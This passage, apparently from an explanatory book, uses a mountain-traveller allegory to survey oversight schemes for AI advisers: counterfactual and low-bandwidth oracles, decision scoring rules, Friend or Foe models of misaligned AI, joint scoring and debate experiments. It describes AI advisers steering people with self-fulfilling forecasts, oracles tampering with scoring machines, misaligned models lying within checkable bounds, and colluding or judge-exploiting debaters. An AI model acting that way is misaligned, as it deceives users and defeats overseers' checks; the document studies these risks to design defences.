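3. If the device erases the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automatic system waits for the outcome and scores the answer for accuracy.
4. If the device spares the answer, the oracle gets a score of zero whatever it wrote. The operators shut it down, and only then does anyone read what it wrote.

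The oracle can therefore earn a score only from answers that have no readers. Suppose the question asks for a number, and the penalty is the squared difference between the answer *o* and the true figure. Let *ε* be the probability of erasure, and let *μ* and *v* be the mean and variance of the true figure when the device erases the answer. The oracle's expected score is

−*ε*[*v* + (*μ* − *o*)²].

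Nobody reads *o* in those cases, so it can't change *μ* or *v*. The oracle does best by answering *μ*, its honest estimate of what would happen if nobody read the answer. If people always read the answer, *o* could change *v* as well, which is why the forecaster on the lonely path preferred 10 per cent to 50.

On the narrow path, 76 per cent of travellers cross when there is no notice, so a counterfactual oracle forecasts 76 per cent. It doesn't have to find a figure that stays correct after people react to it. Once the forecast is posted, only about 34 per cent cross, so travellers have to remember that it is for a day without a notice.

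If hearing that an avalanche will catch her would keep the traveller at home, a truthful forecaster can't tell her so, because the forecast would then be false. A counterfactual oracle can, because it forecasts what would happen if she heard nothing and crossed. On an avalanche day, it says that an avalanche will catch her. She reads this and stays at home, which doesn't contradict the forecast. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out, people who ask about future risks want predictions that stop themselves from coming true.

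On days when the device erases the answer, she crosses without a warning, which lowers her expected payoff to 0.7 − 0.3*ε*. If the device erases one answer in fifty, her payoff is 0.694, but she would still meet an avalanche on about two days a year. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasure happens only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. No real traveller would then go without a warning, but the forecasts would be only as good as the model.

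The villagers also have to ask the right question. If the traveller would stay at home without advice and asks how her day will go, the oracle will forecast that she will be safe at home. She learns nothing about the snow from that, so she should ask about the snow itself. Some questions have no answer unless somebody acts, such as Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle can answer that question usefully only if doctors try the treatment when the device erases the answer.

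### What the design leaves in place

The scoring removes the oracle's reason to steer, though its answers still affect what people do. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes two modes. When people read the answer, the oracle gains nothing by influencing them. It would gain by influencing events when the automatic system scores the answer, but in that mode it has no way to do so. The paper proves that an agent can benefit from controlling something only if a chain of causes runs from that thing to the agent's reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the design as two copies of the world. The answer enters the real copy and the reward comes from the other, so no such chain runs from the answer's effects to the reward.

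Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6. During training, the network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody saw, but not for published ones. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would have done best by forecasting 10.5 for this company, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The forecast would have been exactly right, but publishing it would have raised the profit from 6 to 10.5.

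The design works only if the adviser cares about nothing but the score. An innkeeper who got a small bonus for accurate forecasts that nobody read would still want guests on the days when people did read the forecasts.

### Limiting the list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the "low-bandwidth oracle", has to choose from a short list of answers that its operators have already judged safe. In the strictest version, it can answer only "yes" or "no". This reduces *M*, the set of messages the adviser can send. A message that would persuade the operators to release the oracle isn't on the list, so the oracle can't send it.

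A short list of messages doesn't stop an adviser from controlling a simple choice. The traveller has only two options, and an adviser whom she obeys can get her to take either with one word. In general, the adviser can lead her to at most as many different options as there are messages on the list, so a short list protects her more when she has many options and only a few are dangerous.

People always read a low-bandwidth oracle's answers, so it can also gain from forecasts that come true because people read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking it only questions where the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle gives it. "Will there be an avalanche?" meets this condition, but "Will the lonely path be busy or quiet today?" does not, because travellers who read either answer would make it come true.

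Operators might want to use several of these oracles to get longer answers. Suppose they consider any message of up to five bits safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the answer needs ten bits. They could ask two oracles for half of the answer each. But the combined answer can be dangerous even if each half is harmless, and if the operators score the oracles only after getting both halves, both oracles could gain by producing a dangerous answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check and reward one half before asking for the other. This works only for questions where someone can check half an answer.

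Both designs also restrict what people can ask. *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to these oracles, shows how to get around some of the limits. Suppose a donor wants to know which of a million research projects to fund. A low-bandwidth oracle names a project, the donor funds it along with another picked at random, and the oracle earns its reward if the donor prefers its choice a year later. With a counterfactual oracle, the donor instead promises to fund two random projects and compare them if the device erases the oracle's answer. The oracle forecasts which project would be most likely to win that comparison. The low-bandwidth oracle still has a reason to name a project whose team is good at impressing the donor.

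### When unread answers aren't really unread

*Contest* admits that a counterfactual oracle's answer may mean little to its readers, because it describes a world they don't live in. The two worlds may differ only slightly if the device just leaves one notice off the board. But if the village has had a notice every morning for years, travellers might take a blank board to mean that something terrible has happened to the forecaster, and turn back.

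In the online post *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes discuss an oracle that forecasts a world where it doesn't exist. People in that world would want to build one. The designers could specify a world where oracles are impossible, but it would be so unlike the real one that some forecasts would be useless. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to forecast such a world, either.

They suggest replacing the erased forecast with one from a simpler oracle that always gives the same probabilities. In the village, the board would show a standard notice on erased days. If that notice read 60 per cent, the oracle for the narrow path would forecast 44 per cent, since that is how many travellers would cross after reading the notice. Rubi and Johannes warn against letting the oracle influence the choice of stand-in, and the warning applies to people too. On the lonely path, an innkeeper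 who set the standard notice at 20 per cent would get an honest forecast of 10 per cent on all other days, and 90 per cent of travellers would stay in the village.

Another difficulty is that people who don't get an answer tend to ask again. Suppose the device erases the notice for the narrow path, and the villagers run the oracle once more and post its new forecast of 76 per cent. People read it, and 34 per cent cross. An oracle that predicts this should forecast 34 per cent in its first run. If it predicts that the villagers will keep asking, its forecast moves towards 50 per cent, which is the forecast that remains accurate when people read it. The effect is worse on the lonely path. If 60 per cent would cross without a notice, one repeat raises the forecast to 70 per cent and two raise it to 90.

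Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure. Rubi and Johannes doubt that operators would obey, since they would want the answer and could reword the question.

Two oracles can cause the same trouble even if nobody repeats a question. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle makes its forecast as if nobody will see it, but allows for people seeing the other oracle's forecast. If two inns on the lonely path did this, each oracle would forecast how travellers react to the other inn's board. The forecasts settle only when both are 10, both are 50 or both are 90 per cent. Neither oracle can gain by steering people with its own answer, but together they post a forecast that comes true because people read it.

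A reader of the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* noted that this happens when the owners don't coordinate their random numbers. If both boards went blank on the same days, both oracles would forecast what happens without any notice. But every owner would have to cooperate, including any who preferred forecasts that come true.

An oracle that isn't trying to steer anyone can still pass on a message from someone who is. One reader of *Contest* proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the message that its users would write to their past selves after a week without its answer. The same reader warned that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it would write the message, and the oracle would accurately predict what it wrote. In the village, the innkeeper could do the same by making sure he wrote the letter whenever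 the oracle's answer went unread.

### Whether training would produce such an adviser

So far the argument has assumed that the oracle pursues exactly what its scoring rewards. But engineers don't write a modern AI's aims into it directly. They train it on examples and keep whatever does well. Rubi and Johannes consider an oracle trained on historical records, where its answers never affected the outcome. On every record, an oracle that forecasts what will happen after people read its answer would give the same answer as one that ignores its readers. The two oracles would differ only once people started using them.

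Random erasure is partly a response to this problem. Because the device chooses which answers to score after the oracle has given them, the oracle can't behave well on scored questions and badly on the rest. *Counterfactual Oracles* quotes Paul Christiano describing this as a formal guarantee that training and use don't noticeably differ. But if the device erases one daily forecast in fifty, the village's oracle gets only about seven training examples a year.

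The same post nevertheless calls Armstrong and O'Rourke's claim that their designs are "both safe and useful" wrong or misleading. One concern is that training may produce a system with some other aim that happens to earn good scores. In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner objected that a physical machine computes the scores, and the oracle might tamper with it. The post's author thought the risk would be much smaller if the machine only compared a stored answer with an independently recorded outcome. But an oracle that aimed for high recorded scores would behave just like one that aimed for accurate answers until it found a way to tamper with the machine.

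An oracle might also care about its future scores. It could then use today's answer to frighten people away from the pass for the whole season, since an empty pass is easy to forecast. Shutting the oracle down after each question is meant to prevent such planning, but Rubi and Johannes say current methods can't check whether an AI cares only about the present question.

They do give one reason for optimism. An oracle has to estimate the probabilities before it can work out how to get the best score from them, so training might produce an oracle that does the simpler thing and reports its estimates. On the lonely path, such an oracle would have no preference between 10, 50 and 90 per cent. It would still have to pick one, and they can't say how it would do so.

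### Telling the adviser less

Keeping the adviser ignorant of the outcome stops him from using it, but whether this helps the traveller depends on what he wants. An innkeeper with an empty room can tell her to stay at home without knowing anything about the snow, but her enemy needs to know when an avalanche is coming. If she obeys his recommendations, an enemy who knows about the snow can bring her expected payoff down to −0.3. One who doesn't know can bring it down only to 0, by keeping her at home every day. A friend can get her 0.7 if he knows and 0.4 if he doesn't. Withholding the snow reports therefore raises her expected payoff by 0.3 if the adviser is her enemy and lowers it by 0.3 if he is her friend.

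In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) study this trade-off for a doctor advised by an AI. The AI is either aligned and tries to help, or misaligned and tries to do harm, and the doctor can't tell which. A risky treatment would work for 40 per cent of patients. Treating a patient is worth 1 if it works and −1 if it doesn't, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Without the AI, the doctor treats nobody.

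The doctor can give the AI an attribute of the patients, such as the pattern of their irregular heartbeats, that splits them into two groups, one with 40 per cent of the patients and the other with 60 per cent. Only the AI knows how the attribute relates to the treatment. It reports a success rate for each group, and the doctor treats any group whose reported rate is at least one half. The doctor can check only that the reported rates average to 40 per cent across all patients.

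In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who would benefit. An aligned AI reports this, the doctor treats them, and the payoff is 0.4. A misaligned AI that knows the same fact reports a success rate of two-thirds in the larger group and zero in the smaller one. These rates pass the check, since 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. The doctor treats the larger group, 60 per cent of the patients, none of whom benefit, and the payoff is −0.6.

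The doctor can reduce the possible harm by choosing an attribute that picks out a smaller group:

| Share of patients the attribute picks out | Best case | Worst case | Best choice if the chance of misalignment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 | −0.6 | Below one-third |
| Just under 20% | 0.2 | −0.2 | Between one-third and one-half |
| None | 0 | 0 | Above one-half |

Making the smaller group just under 20 per cent of patients works well because of the check. To get the doctor to treat the other group, slightly more than 80 per cent of patients, a misaligned AI would have to claim that at least half of them would benefit. That would be more than 40 per cent of all patients, so the doctor would know the AI was lying. The AI can therefore mislead the doctor only about the smaller group.

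Fudenberg and Liang prove that this middle choice matters only when between one-third and two-thirds of patients would benefit. Outside that range, each increase in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount. A doctor who weighs the two cases by their probabilities should therefore give the AI full scope if the best case is more likely than the worst, and none if it is less likely.

The traveller is outside the range, because the pass is safe on 70 per cent of days. Suppose the sky is red on 30 per cent of mornings, and only the guide knows what this means. If red skies come exactly on avalanche days and he tells her so, she averages 0.7. If all the avalanches come on clear mornings, a guide who is her enemy can tell her that red means danger. She then stays at home on 30 safe days in every 100 and crosses on the other 70, including all 30 avalanche days, for an average of 0.1.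 He can't lower her average further, because she knows how often the pass is safe. If he explained a sign that appears on only 10 per cent of mornings, she would average between 0.3 and 0.5. If there were no sign, he couldn't change her average of 0.4.

The doctor may also know that an attribute can't be completely misleading. Suppose the treatment works for 30 per cent of patients and the AI is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. If the attribute could mean anything, the doctor would expect to gain nothing from the AI. Fudenberg and Liang show that the doctor does better with an attribute that could prove a patient will benefit but never that a patient won't. Here, the best such attribute picks out about 16 per cent of patients, and every group of patients has a success rate of at least 16 per cent. An aligned AI adds 0.16 and a misaligned one subtracts only 0.11, since some of the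 patients it wrongly recommends benefit anyway. The average gain is less than 0.03, and the doctor has to be right about the 16 per cent minimum before asking the AI.

These results take the most extreme possibilities for what the attribute means, so they give the limits of what could happen, not a forecast. They also assume that the AI either shares all the doctor's aims or opposes them all, while most advisers in this story fall somewhere in between. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) considers AI systems whose values partly differ from their users'. It finds that handing over every decision requires near-perfect alignment, but that people can reasonably hand over particular kinds of decision to a moderately misaligned system if it is sufficiently better informed than they are.

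The cautious guide is an adviser of this kind. The traveller did better on her usual pass by obeying him than she would have with no guide, although he exaggerated how bad an avalanche would be. On a different pass, where he estimated the danger at 0.4 every day, he would always warn her and she would never want to obey him.

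## Rewarding advisers for accuracy and setting them against each other

The traveller could also try paying her adviser to be honest. The usual way is to reward him for accurate forecasts, which works well when his forecast can't affect the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather.

Suppose he gives a probability *p* that something will happen, and let *x* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. She pays him

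1 − (*x* − *p*)².

If he believes the probability is *q*, he expects to earn

1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*p* − *q*)².

His forecast affects only the last term, which costs him nothing when *p* equals *q*, so he does best by saying what he believes. A scoring rule is "proper" if no forecast has a higher expected score than the honest one, and "strictly proper" if every other forecast has a lower one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, point out that a flat fee of $5 is proper too, though it gives him no reason to be accurate.

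### When the forecast decides which option gets tested

Suppose the traveller now has two paths into the next valley. Path A gets her there before dark with probability 0.6, and path B with probability 0.1. She asks a guide to forecast her chance of arriving before dark on each path, then takes the one with the higher forecast. She scores him only on that path, since she never learns how the other would have gone.

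| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Path she takes | His expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.76 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.91 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | B | 0.61 |

If he is honest, he earns 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.76. If he tells her that A has only a 5 per cent chance, she takes B, and he earns 1 − 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.91. His claim about A is never tested because she didn't choose A. Overstating B's chance would also lead her to choose B, but that false forecast would be tested and would reduce his earnings.

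His record would look excellent, because over 100 trips he would forecast a 10 per cent chance each time and she would arrive before dark on about ten of them. He steers her to B because he scores better when the result is close to certain, and B's result is closer to certain than A's. He has nothing against her arriving. If A's chance is 0.6, he gains by steering her to B whenever B's chance is below 0.4.

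*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a medical example. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For one type of patient, the risk is 90 per cent without extra care and 20 per cent with it. A forecaster who gives a single figure scores best by saying exactly 70 per cent, which is just too low to trigger the extra care, so 90 per cent of these patients die. If the hospital asked for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, the forecaster would say 90 per cent without it and something even higher with it, making the care look harmful. The hospital would then withhold the care, and under the rule above the forecaster would score 0.91, compared with 0.84 for telling the truth.

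Markets have the same weakness. Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that a decision-maker could run a betting market on each option, use the prices to choose one, and cancel all bets on the others. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power this way. Market prices put solar's chance of making a profit at two-thirds and wind's at two-fifths. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only one-third. If he says so, the company picks wind, and he earns nothing because he hasn't improved the wind forecast. So he gives his real forecast for solar but claims that wind has no chance. The company then picks solar, and he earns a reward for correcting the solar forecast.

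Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring formula can solve the problem if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast and the score is symmetric, meaning it doesn't depend on which outcome she wants. Later researchers avoided this result by dropping one of these conditions or adding another adviser.

### Taking the worse option now and then

Chen and colleagues drop the first condition. The traveller could choose at random, taking the path with the higher forecast 95 per cent of the time and the other path 5 per cent of the time. She would then divide the guide's score by the probability of the path she took. A forecast that she tests on one trip in twenty therefore counts twenty times as much when she tests it.

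On average, each forecast scores what it would have scored if she had always tested it. If the guide is honest about both paths, his expected total is 0.76 + 0.91, or 1.67. If he calls A a 5 per cent chance, his expected score for A falls to 0.46 and his total to 1.37. His expected score doesn't depend on which path she favours, so he has no reason to influence her. The counterfactual oracle, which was scored only when nobody read its answer, also depended on random testing.

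She can't avoid the randomness. If two guides' beliefs differ only about a path she will never take, any given set of forecasts earns both the same expected score. The same forecasts are therefore best for both, so at least one guide can get his best expected score by misreporting what he thinks. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If students know that he never picks the last question, they won't study for it.

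The loss seems small here, because taking path B on one trip in twenty lowers her chance of arriving from 60 to 57.5 per cent. She could reduce it further by taking the worse path on only one trip in a thousand, but then she might owe the guide nearly a thousand times the usual payment after a single trip. The main difficulty arises when the worse option is terrible, because, as Hudson points out, people often can't commit to taking such an option at random. A traveller who promised to cross under an avalanche on a certain roll of the dice would probably break her promise, and a guide who expected this would have no reason to be honest about the pass.

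### Giving the adviser a share in the result

The other condition was that the score does not depend on what the decision-maker wants. Oesterheld and Conitzer drop this condition in *Decision Scoring Rules*. Their decision-maker follows the expert's recommendation and pays him according to how well things turn out for her.

The simplest way is to give the guide a fixed share. If he gets one coin whenever she arrives before dark, he expects 0.6 coins from recommending A and 0.1 from recommending B, so he recommends A. But she doesn't learn from his recommendation how good A is. To learn that too, she can take a share that pays one coin if she arrives before dark and sell it to him a little at a time, at a price that rises steadily from 0 to 1.

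If he recommends A, he keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6. He then holds 0.6 of a share, from which she can read what he thinks A's chance is. He has paid 0.18 for a holding worth 0.36 to him, a profit of 0.18. If he recommended B, he would stop at 0.1 and make a profit of only 0.005. So he does best by recommending honestly and revealing his true estimate.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper rule of this kind amounts to giving the expert shares or selling them to him. They also prove that such a rule can reward him for revealing only the recommended option's expected payoff to her. One path might always give her 0.2, while another gives her 1 on 60 per cent of trips and −1 on the rest. Both average 0.2, so the guide gains nothing by telling her which kind of path she is taking. If she offered him a bonus for getting such details right, he would again have a reason to recommend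 whichever path was easiest to predict.

Hudson objects that the decision-maker has to put a number on every result, which can be very hard. The method can also fail if the outcome changes what she values or what she can report. For example, the woman who married the man the AI had picked out for her would have given the AI its full reward.

A decision-maker who consults several experts in this way also can't let any of them bet against her, because that expert would then profit if things went badly. She generally can't pay them according to how much they change her mind either, so she may have to pay an expert whose information turns out to be useless. Oesterheld and Conitzer do find exceptions. If one expert's recommendation has already settled the choice, she can safely pay another for a plain forecast of the result, since his forecast can't affect what she does.

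These rules are also designed for advisers who don't care which option she takes, apart from their pay, but the innkeeper with an empty room wants her to stay. On a safe day she gains 1 by crossing, so if her scheme pays him *c* for each unit of her payoff and a room earns him *r*, he will send her over the pass only if *c* is greater than *r*.

### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson's own solution keeps the symmetric score and lets the decision-maker take the best option every time, but it needs at least two advisers. Each adviser's score is his accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so with two advisers, one gains what the other loses. The decision-maker judges each option by the most favourable forecast any adviser has given for it, and takes the option whose most favourable forecast is highest.

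Suppose two guides both know the true chances, 0.6 for A and 0.1 for B:

| What they forecast | Path she takes | First guide's score | Second guide's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | A | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first calls A a 0.05 chance | A | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Both call A a 0.05 chance | B | 0 | 0 |
| Both call B a 0.9 chance | B | 0 | 0 |

One guide alone can no longer steer the person choosing away from path A by understating its chance of success. She still has the other guide's forecast of 0.6, so she takes A and tests the false forecast. If both guides understate A's chance, she takes B, but either guide could then gain 0.30 by telling the truth about A. If both overstate B's chance, either could gain 0.64 by giving the true figure while she follows the other's exaggeration. The guides also have no reason to prefer the more predictable path, because it raises both their accuracies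 equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

Hudson proves that whenever no adviser could gain by changing his own forecasts, the decision-maker takes the option she would most prefer if she knew the truth, and all the advisers are honest about that option. They lose nothing by being honest about the other options, but they may also lose nothing by lying about them. For example, both guides could say that B has no chance at all. Hudson also proves that any symmetric score that guarantees this choice and honesty about it must set the advisers against each other in this way, so designers are unlikely to arrive at one by accident.

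A decision-maker with many options can split the list in two, ask the advisers which half to keep, and repeat, instead of asking about each option. A thousand options take about ten rounds. If she averages the forecasts rather than following the most favourable ones, the theorem still holds for two advisers, provided her preferences meet a standard condition of decision theory. With three or more advisers, it can fail, because one honest adviser may be unable to outweigh the rest.

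The theorem assumes the advisers know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, an adviser can gain by steering her towards an option he knows more about than his rival does. Suppose path B has improved overnight to a 0.55 chance, and only the first guide has heard. If both guides say what they believe, she takes A and they both score zero. But if the first guide puts B at 0.61, she takes B. His forecast is off by 0.06 and his rival's by 0.45, so he gains about 0.20, and she ends up on the slightly worse path.

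Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an invented world with eight options and eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually chose the option that looked best to it, and the training deliberately rewarded a network for how its forecasts affected that choice. Without protection, the network became very accurate about whichever option the decision-maker took but much less accurate about the options as a whole, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When the network instead competed against a copy of itself, both its overall accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept rising.

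In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a network removed the manipulation faster and more completely than training in which forecasts couldn't affect the choice. Hudson wants to see the method work in more complex settings with real data. The competitors in these experiments were versions of one network, so they differed less than two experts who have studied different things would.

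### Rivals with opposite interests

Every scheme so far needs a result that the decision-maker can check afterwards. When she can't check it, or can't pay, she may still learn something by listening to advisers who disagree.

Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, examined the common belief that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. In their model, the parties can withhold information but can't fake it. They found that a sophisticated decision-maker who knows what a single adviser wants may not need competition, because she can assume the worst about anything he withholds. The mule drivers showed their certificates for the same reason. If she is unsophisticated or poorly informed, competition generally isn't enough, but it can make up for her weaknesses when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Gentzkow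 and Kamenica describe this condition as having at least one party who wants the truth known, whatever the truth is.

The two innkeepers meet this condition. On avalanche days, the village innkeeper wants the traveller to know about the danger, and on safe days, the innkeeper across the pass wants her to know that it is safe. On the morning with five danger reports and five safety reports, the village innkeeper repeats all the danger reports and the other repeats all the safety reports. Each man tells her what the other leaves out, so she doesn't have to guess what is missing. A trusting traveller who hears both men ends up at 0.30, as she would if she had heard the full set of ten.

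Setting advisers against each other works only if they have the same facts. If the innkeeper across the pass has heard only three of the safety reports, she gets five danger reports and three safety ones. Her estimate of the probability of danger rises to 0.63, and she stays at home. The method would also fail if both men could invent reports, since each could then match whatever the other said.

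A second innkeeper in the village would not help, because he also wants her to stay. The danger is greater if she thinks the two are independent, because she might take their agreement as confirmation when they agree only because both have empty rooms to fill.

### Experiments with debating experts

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed using this kind of rivalry to supervise AI systems that know more than the people checking them. In this method, called "debate", two equally capable systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Researchers usually compare it with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

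Many of the early experiments used reading-comprehension questions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which both debaters have read the text and the judge sees only what they say about it. The judge is like the traveller, who has access to the snow reports only through the innkeepers.

Short debates did not help judges in 2022, but in 2023 Michael and colleagues found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing a lone adviser. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker ones judge, and that judges were more accurate when the researchers optimised the debaters for persuasiveness. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), many of the human judges' mistakes with a lone adviser happened because he obscured the relevant evidence.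 An opponent who has read the same text can point to the passage the adviser is avoiding.

The comparison put the lone adviser at a disadvantage, however, because the researchers gave him the wrong answer to defend half of the time. A judge who always believed him would have been right only half of the time. An adviser who could choose which answer to defend might have done much better. The advantage of debate also shrank when judges could read the text themselves, which suggests that part of the advantage came from debaters quoting evidence that judges couldn't otherwise see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that when the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

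More recent studies have dropped the hidden text and relied on the debaters knowing more. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 in 448 debates and 448 sessions with a lone AI adviser. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2 per cent before a debate to 70.1 per cent after it. With a lone adviser, it went from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. A lone adviser who agreed with people made them surer of their view, whether or not it was true, and people often resisted one who disagreed.

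In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each copy made three short speeches. Human judges made 507 judgments in all, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the general subject.

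| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One judge, lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of judges, weighted vote after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Unlike the lone adviser, debate clearly improved people's answers. But each question had only two possible answers, and single judges finished less than 8 points above what they would have scored by guessing. They also started about 10 points lower than the people who heard a lone adviser, which left them more room to improve. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant, so it may have been due to chance.

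Nobody had told the debaters what each judge believed beforehand. The innkeeper chose his two danger reports to suit one particular traveller, and a debater who knew the judge's beliefs might be harder to resist because he could choose his arguments in the same way.

AI judges benefited less reliably from debate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 79.0 per cent, although the fall was just short of statistical significance. Adding more AI judges didn't produce a significant improvement.

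Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated why debate helps some AI judges and not others. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a second said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. The first model always defended its own answer, which made the comparison with a lone adviser fairer than in the earlier studies. Debate helped in three of the five model combinations they tried. In those three, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and about as many of the correct ones.

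Elasky and colleagues think that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of just reporting the objection. Neither condition held in the two combinations where debate failed, and the judges there checked the solutions much less often once a critic had joined in. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis because they had only five combinations. They also found that further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so most of the benefit came from one independent opinion. For the traveller, that would mean asking one other person who has seen the snow and then checking what he says.

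### When both advisers are wrong

A second adviser can correct the first only if they don't make the same mistakes. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) divides cases into those where both advisers are right, those where one is right, and those where both are wrong. If the judge accepts whatever the advisers agree on, she is right when both are right and wrong when both are wrong. When only one is right, her accuracy depends on how well she can choose between them.

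Suppose each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time:

| Their mistakes | Both right | They disagree | Both wrong | She picks the right one 75% of the time | She tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 64% | 32% | 4% | 88% | 80% |
| Partly shared | 75% | 10% | 15% | 82.5% | 80% |
| Identical | 80% | 0% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Having two advisers doesn't help a judge who can't tell which one is right, no matter how independent the advisers are. A judge who can tell three times out of four gains 8 points if the advisers' mistakes are independent, but nothing if they always make the same ones. Two copies of one AI model may well share many mistakes because they learned from the same data.

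Making advisers take opposite sides can also lead to worse decisions. If one of them always has to defend the wrong answer, they never agree, so the judge always has to choose between them. A judge who chooses correctly 75 per cent of the time would do better to believe either adviser's honest opinion if each adviser is right 80 per cent of the time. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* proves that with a weak judge, letting advisers try to settle their differences beats making them compete, as long as their confidence roughly matches how often they are right.

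That advice suits honest advisers but would be dangerous with two innkeepers from the same village. They could also defeat joint scoring. When both guides disparaged path A, each could have gained 0.30 by telling the truth. If getting her onto path B is worth more than that to each of them, both will keep lying, and their scores will stay at zero, just as if both had been honest.

### Arguments the judge can't follow

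Even when the advisers have opposed interests and independent knowledge, the better argument may be too hard for the judge to follow. A dishonest debater can build a long case containing a mistake that the judge can't find. His opponent may know that the case is wrong but be unable to explain why in terms she understands. Theorists have designed forms of debate meant to reduce this problem, but Elasky and colleagues didn't test them. They cite a 2025 study of four kinds of supervision, including debate, in which all four worked less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

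Carro and colleagues cite recent work in which AI debaters trained on mathematics problems also learned to exploit their AI judge's weaknesses. In their own study, some groups of judges were copies of the same AI model and discussed their answers with each other. In these groups, judges who were right but outnumbered gave way more often than judges who were wrong but outnumbered, even when they had started out more confident. Groups of different models showed the opposite pattern, which is a reason to consult a varied group of judges.

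One proposal is to study the problem with chess, where a strong player can see things that a weak one can't follow. A weak player faces a somewhat better opponent and gets advice on each move from several experts. Some of them secretly want her to lose, and she doesn't know which. The experiment would test whether she plays better with their advice than without it.

Chess works well for setting experts against each other because they can argue about specific moves. If one recommends taking a knight, another can show the player the reply that traps her queen, and she can check it on the board. But a hostile expert can choose bad moves whose refutations are ten moves deep, which makes them harder for her to check. He can also earn her trust by recommending excellent moves for most of the game, then give bad advice once, when it matters most.

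She also has to keep choosing correctly. If following the wrong advice at any of 20 moments would lose the game, and she picks the right expert 95 per cent of the time, she gets through all 20 in only about 36 per cent of games. A player who ignored the experts would make more mistakes of her own, but no expert could steer her into them.
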